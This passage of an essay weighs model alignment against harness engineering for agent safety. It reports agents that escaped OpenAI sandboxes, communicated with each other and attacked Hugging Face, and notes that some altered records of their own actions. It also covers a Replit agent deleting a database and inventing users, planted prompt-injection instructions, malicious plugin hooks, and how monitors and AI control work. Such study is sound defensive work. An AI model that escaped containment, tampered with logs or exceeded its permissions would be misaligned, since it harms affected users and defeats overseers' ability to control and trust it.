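The agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face are evidence about both layers. The sandboxes did not fully isolate the agents, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products, including automatic review of actions. It was also not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it tested this retrospectively, after using its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring.

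The models failed as well. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI and found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks impossible to complete as intended, and they hoped to learn how the evaluation scored them.

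Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part, and one of them called the activity malicious. Between three and six considered reporting it to a human or another outside party, but none did.

These refusals show that an agent in the same situation could decline, so under the counterfactual test the attack was a model-decided failure, even though better isolation would also have stopped it. OpenAI's later tests support the same conclusion, since the tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. A system prompt works by changing what the model does, so some of that reduction probably came from restraint that the model already had but the evaluation had not elicited.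 OpenAI doesn't report how much came from the prompt and how much from the rest of the harness.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar reads the incident as mainly an engineering failure. He argues that ordinary monitoring of network traffic could have caught it, and that agents should never be able to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly small tests, which supports his second point. But as with Grok, the fact that an outside fix would have worked doesn't show that a better-aligned model would still have joined the attack. OpenAI plans changes to infrastructure, monitoring and training, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The training is meant to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

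### Models that review the harness

A model can also help with the harness by writing the code for a permission gate, looking for paths that bypass it, or comparing a plugin update with the previous version before the loader installs it. Suppose an update to a formatting plugin adds a session-start hook that reads the user's password file. Unlike a scanner with fixed rules, a reviewing model can recognize that a formatter doesn't need passwords and hold back the update.

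Suppose the hook would succeed in 80% of sessions and the reviewer misses 5% of such updates. The average probability of theft in a session then falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, whichever model runs the agent. The reviewer is part of the harness, so when it blocks a theft, the harness prevented it rather than the original agent's alignment, even if the same model does both jobs.

The reviewer becomes part of the trusted computing base, so its errors and alignment now matter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a model in this position makes the safeguard probabilistic, with no precise specification to verify it against. The reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written, such as a comment in the update claiming that the security team has already approved it.

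In the investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far more material than people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say they could not have done the work in that time without it. But the model made errors that took them some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

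A developer can reduce this dependence by asking the model for something others can check, such as a patch or a formal rule, instead of a verdict. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) proposes that agents draft machine-checkable versions of written security standards for review. People can test a draft before accepting it, and ordinary code can then apply it the same way every time.

Zhou and Zhang propose a similar document for tools, called an effect contract, which lists the data a tool may read, where it may send that data and what it may change. A model could draft the contract and compare it with each new version of the tool. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service, the user's old permission may no longer cover it, even though its name and arguments are the same. But if the model leaves the new destination out of the contract, a check against the contract will pass, and the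 tool will forward the data no matter how well the agent's own model behaves.

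## How alignment research could divide the work between model and system

Researchers need a way to decide which problems to address in the model and which in the software around it, because training cannot stop a session-start hook from running, and an access rule cannot capture whether Tom wanted Priya to know about his treatment. They have made several conflicting proposals since 2024.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

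In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most safety questions cannot be answered without knowing where and how people will use the model. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any deadline reminder, because the harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defenses, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, to be where attackers use a model's output.

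Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They write mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which models should refuse to produce because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing between them takes judgment about each case, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. The disagreement is mostly about the default, since Narayanan and Kapoor look outside the model first but don't call model alignment useless, while O'Keefe has no default.

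For agents, the counterfactual test settles some of O'Keefe's cases. If changing the model could not alter the probability of a failure, the work of preventing it has to happen outside the model. In both the phishing example and the example of the security report that a hook replaced, the model receives the same input in the harmful case as in the harmless one.

### Content for the model, actions for the system

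Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, draw the line between what a model writes and what an agent does. The harm in a defamatory paragraph is in the text, so a model can learn to avoid writing it. The harm in deleting an account depends on whether the user allowed the deletion. Their condition for a properly limited action is:

authority the action uses ⊆ authority the user granted

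An agent that cleans up one folder with a tool that can change the whole account is using more access than the task needs, even if it changes nothing outside the folder. A test that records only whether the agent refused or complied would miss this. Li and Zhao argue that the limit on access is absent from the text a model reads, so training can't teach a model to respect it. A monitor outside the model has to compare the access the agent uses with that limit.

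In one experiment, researchers planted text asking an agent to delete a user's account as part of a product test. The original model refused. A version trained to resist prompt injection followed the instructions in 78% of such attacks, apparently because the text contained none of the phrases it had learned to associate with attacks. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.

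These results are strong evidence against one way of training models, but they also undermine Li and Zhao's broader conclusion that action safety cannot be trained. The original model refused after reading the same text, so the text must have contained some reason to refuse. The user's grant need not be missing from the context, because a harness can put it there. In the HarnessAudit tests, models in the same harness differed widely in how well they kept to permitted records, which suggests that restraint depends on the model.

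Li and Zhao's division also leaves no one responsible for some failures. They place the monitor where the agent calls its tools, but hook commands and scheduled scripts never pass through that point. Assigning actions to "the system" is therefore too vague, because one part of the system may be causing harm while another checks the model.

### Doubts about solving alignment at all

Großmann argues that alignment cannot be solved once and for all. People disagree about values, and their values change, partly in response to AI, so there is no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a system will meet it in every situation. Systems that are aligned individually may still do harm together. One study he cites used models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles its model should follow. Teams of agents built from these models met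 business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics.

Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions, and he still considers alignment an important way to control risk. A rule such as "change only the files in this folder" is a very narrow objective. His doubts about guarantees also apply to monitors, so they aren't a reason to prefer the harness to the model. His remedies are mostly institutional. He wants people to keep observing AI's effects after release, and whoever deploys an agent to remain identifiable and accountable.

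### Fifty-two incidents

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed empirical case for moving effort to the harness. It argues that the harness should block dangerous actions and refuse to accept a task as finished until the record of the run contains evidence that a program can check.

Researchers collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving agents and language models, from March 2016 to January 2026. Assessing each one, they judged that a harness with several layers of defense would have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals.

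The survey does not assess whether a better-aligned model would have prevented the same 40 incidents, so the number could be anywhere from none to all. In one case, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users. In another, ChatGPT gave a New York lawyer six court decisions that did not exist. A permission gate could have stopped the deletion, and a lookup could have exposed the false citations. But both failures are model-decided, because the harm would also have been prevented by a model that obeyed the freeze or replied that it had no such decisions to cite.

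Ng and colleagues write that the model's training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive" in cases like these, but their survey can't show this. Elsewhere they more carefully describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not causal proof. They also made their judgments in hindsight, imagining a suitable harness after learning what had gone wrong. Some of their harness layers are filters that use another trained model, so part of the credit may belong to training.

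Their second survey is more useful for deciding what to build. It covers 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent wrongly presented its work as correct or complete. For each case, they identified the least evidence that would have exposed the error, such as a citation lookup (8 cases), a captured log (8) or a test run (7). They then examined 12 public agents and harnesses. Eleven recorded tool output, but only two, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and a benchmark, documented a check that required evidence before a task counted as complete.

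Most of these products could add such a check using records they already keep. It would come too late to prevent a database from being deleted, as Ng and colleagues acknowledge, and it would be only as reliable as the test it uses. They cite a study in which 7.8% of apparently correct code repairs failed when researchers ran more of the developers' tests. The check's evidence also has to come from a recorder that hooks can't alter.

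### Counting papers by their titles

Ng and colleagues also searched the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. Of the papers they tagged as alignment research, 58% to 64% were about training and 5% to 8% about controls on deployed systems. They estimate that training papers outnumber deployment papers by a factor of 8 to 12.

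A title may not reveal what a paper is about, and roughly a third of the tagged papers fall into neither group. The bigger problem is the choice of conferences, because researchers who work on sandboxes and permissions usually publish at security conferences. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found 72 papers centered on language models at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 38 of them concerned the security and safety of the models themselves.

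If Ng and colleagues had tagged 1,000 papers, a total invented here for illustration, about 600 would concern training and 65 deployment, a ratio of about 9 to 1. Adding 38 deployment papers would reduce it to about 6 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the share of work on controls around models, since many of the 38 papers probably concern attacks on models instead.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) later found 116 primary papers on agent security published between January 2021 and April 2026. It drew on security venues and preprints as well as machine-learning conferences. None of these counts would include older research on access control, although much of it applies directly to agents.

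*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reported findings similar to those of Ng and colleagues. It classified 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of their papers addressed high-stakes deployment issues, such as medical use, financial use and persuasion.

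The imbalance is therefore probably real but less than 8- to 12-fold. Its size also doesn't measure how much work each side needs. Training a model to recognize a confidence like Tom's may take hundreds of papers, while fixing the Plugin4Shell flaw took one line of code.

### Dividing the work by contract

Another approach is to specify, for each part of the agent, what it needs from the other parts (the assumption) and what it delivers if that need is met (the guarantee), often with a stated probability. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. Parts can be chained when the guarantee of one satisfies the assumption of the next.

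Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three such layers. Their example is a robot that has to visit three rooms in a care home:

- The user layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and the home's rules before the robot looks at its surroundings.
- The operational layer uses sensors to check whether conditions permit the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
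- The functional layer controls the robot's movements and the force of its arm while it acts.

Each layer needs information unavailable to the previous one. For example, checking the plan alone cannot reveal that a room is temporarily closed.

Researchers can adapt the same structure to a coding agent. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a login bug and run the tests, but not to publish anything.

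| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request comes from someone with authority over the project | The plan changes only the login code and its tests, and publishes nothing | The model and a check on its plan |
| Operational | The plan is as guaranteed above | The project is the right one, no production passwords are within reach, and every hook and tool server matches an approved version | The extension loader and the permission gate |
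| Functional | The setting is as guaranteed above | Every process the agent or a hook starts stays inside the project folder and off the network, and an outside recorder keeps the test results | The operating system and the sandbox |

Now suppose that a plugin update has added a password-stealing hook that runs at session start. The plan is still correct, so the user layer detects no problem. The operational layer compares the hook with the approved version and blocks it from loading. This comparison must finish before the harness starts any hook. If the loader skips it, the loader's guarantee is false, and an investigator can tell which component failed. The sandbox might still stop the theft, but its developers did not promise that it would work under those conditions.

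Planted instructions would test a different guarantee, that the model's plan matches the user's request. If the model follows a comment in a test file and plans to upload the project's settings, the plan no longer matches. A coding agent revises its plan whenever it reads something new, so the harness has to check the plan against the request throughout the session.

Bensalem and colleagues treat the model as a fixed black box and leave training out of their proposal. Giving the model its own contract would help alignment research. The contract could assume that the model's context contains the user's current rules and unaltered tool results. In return, the model's developer would guarantee that, at a measured rate, the model requests only steps within those rules and asks when they don't settle the matter. A model that deletes emails with the rule against it in its context has broken the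 guarantee, but if compaction dropped that rule, the harness had already broken the assumption.

### What the probabilities add

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold in a session. Bensalem and colleagues give a lower bound that doesn't require the layers to fail independently:

P(all three hold) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

With invented values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995, the lower bound is 0.965, so at most 35 sessions in 1,000 would break a guarantee. The probability that every guarantee holds can't exceed 0.98, the value for the weakest layer, so a perfect sandbox would not make up for a poor loader.

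Nobody can yet supply reliable values, so for now the written assumptions are more useful than the numbers. Each step in a session depends on earlier ones, which rules out the simplest statistical methods. Each new model version requires new measurements. A rate measured in ordinary use is also a poor predictor of the rate when an attacker can choose the conditions.

Bensalem and colleagues' claim that safe deployment requires at least three layers is less convincing. They argue that any design with fewer either leaves something unchecked or contains the three stages in hidden form. This makes the claim hard to refute, because they can count a successful two-layer design as a three-layer one. A coding agent doesn't have to control an arm many times a second, and one process monitor could reasonably check both its surroundings and its actions, though the contracts would still be worth writing.

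### Whether this is just computer security

A skeptic could accept all this and still say these problems have nothing to do with alignment. Malicious updates, dishonest intermediaries and duplicated payments existed long before language models. Security engineers have studied them for decades and know how to fix them. If alignment researchers take them on, they may do the work badly and neglect questions about models that few others can answer.

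This argument is largely right about who should repair the faults. Checking a plugin against its pinned version requires no theory of human values. Calling the missing check an alignment failure would also make it harder to see what training can achieve.

Alignment researchers' claims about what agents will do depend on the harness. A developer who tests a model and concludes that the agent won't leak passwords assumes that no other code in the agent will leak them. A researcher who studies transcripts to find out why an agent ran a command assumes that the model wrote the command, but a relay can change it. Alignment researchers have to state these assumptions and check whether they hold, but they don't have to secure every plugin loader.

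Some of the work also requires both kinds of expertise. Security engineers can protect a stored rule from tampering, but someone has to know that compaction loses rules and that models then break them. Researchers who study how to contain misaligned models rely on sandboxes, monitors and logs, so their safeguards may fail if a hook can alter the log.

### How laboratories divide responsibility

Google DeepMind already includes computer security in its plans for misaligned AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defense. The first is to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. The second is to limit the harm if that training fails, by treating the AI as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can do and monitoring what it does.

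The document sorts risks into four areas:

- Misuse, in which a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause harm.
- Misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- Mistakes, in which the AI's outputs cause harm without its knowing.
- Structural risks, which arise among many people, organizations or AI systems.

The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment. It leaves mistakes to standard safety engineering, such as testing, because Shah and colleagues expect these practices to make severe harm from mistakes very unlikely. They are concerned with harm on a scale that affects humanity, so a stolen password would usually fall outside the plan anyway.

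A failure caused by a session-start hook fits none of the four areas well, because the user gave no harmful instruction and the model produced no output. Shah and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, but a laboratory that assigned its work by the list could leave such failures unassigned. Treating the model as the insider has a similar limit, because that approach doesn't restrict plugins.

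Laboratories also pass some responsibility to others, as OpenAI does with the outside tool servers that Codex uses. According to Strauss and colleagues, when another company builds a product on a laboratory's model, safety explicitly becomes that company's responsibility. They found little or no published research on how many of these companies add safeguards or how well those safeguards work.

### Who researches, tests and answers for each failure

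The counterfactual test suggests dividing the work by class of failure. Here, "answering" for a failure means explaining and repairing it, not being legally liable for it.

| Class of failure | Who researches it | Who tests for it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-decided, such as obeying a planted instruction | Alignment researchers, with security researchers working to limit the damage | The model's developer, using several harnesses and many runs | The model's developer for the harmful choice, and the harness's developer for a faulty context or a missing limit |
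| Model-triggered, such as a hook that runs after an edit or a payment that goes through twice | Security and software engineers, with alignment researchers studying when a model should check first | The harness's developer, using scripted tool calls in place of a model | Whoever controls the component that turned a proper request into harm |
| Model-independent, such as a session-start hook or a relay that replaces replies | Security engineers | The harness's developer, without a model, and outside auditors for relays | The harness's developer for code it let run, the relay's operator for altered messages, and the deployer for scripts it scheduled |

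Harness failures and model-decided failures need different tests. A short script can request an edit and check whether it sets off an unapproved hook, and the result doesn't depend on what a model generates. This test is easy enough to repeat for every release of the harness. Tests for model-decided failures take many runs and careful records. Evertz and colleagues found at least one methodological flaw in every paper they reviewed, and a common one was not identifying the exact version of the model used. For agents, the record should also include the version and settings of the harness.

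Deciding who is responsible is harder when several parties could have prevented the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe liability for misuse as extremely messy, but mention a legal principle that assigns responsibility to whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. For a malicious plugin update, that is usually the harness's developer. The plugin's author is more to blame but may be impossible to find. Each user would have to inspect every update, whereas the developer can add one check that protects all users.

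Other failures involve both the model and the harness. When an agent loses a rule during compaction and then deletes emails, the harness's developer should explain why the rule disappeared, and the model's developer should explain why the model didn't ask first. The two problems need different repairs even if the same company built both parts, as Anthropic and OpenAI often have.

Testing each part separately can also miss harm that comes from how the parts interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of an employee who tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves messages about late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Each party can usually see and control only its own components, and typically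 nobody sees them all. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine the interactions between components as well as test the model.

An agent's deployer is best placed to run that test, because only the deployer has the particular combination of model, plugins, relay and schedule. But the deployer may be unable to read a remote tool's code or see what happens inside a relay. It could get some of the missing information by contract, requiring every plugin's supplier to list the files and addresses its hooks use. It could then run the assembled agent under a process monitor and look for anything not on the list.
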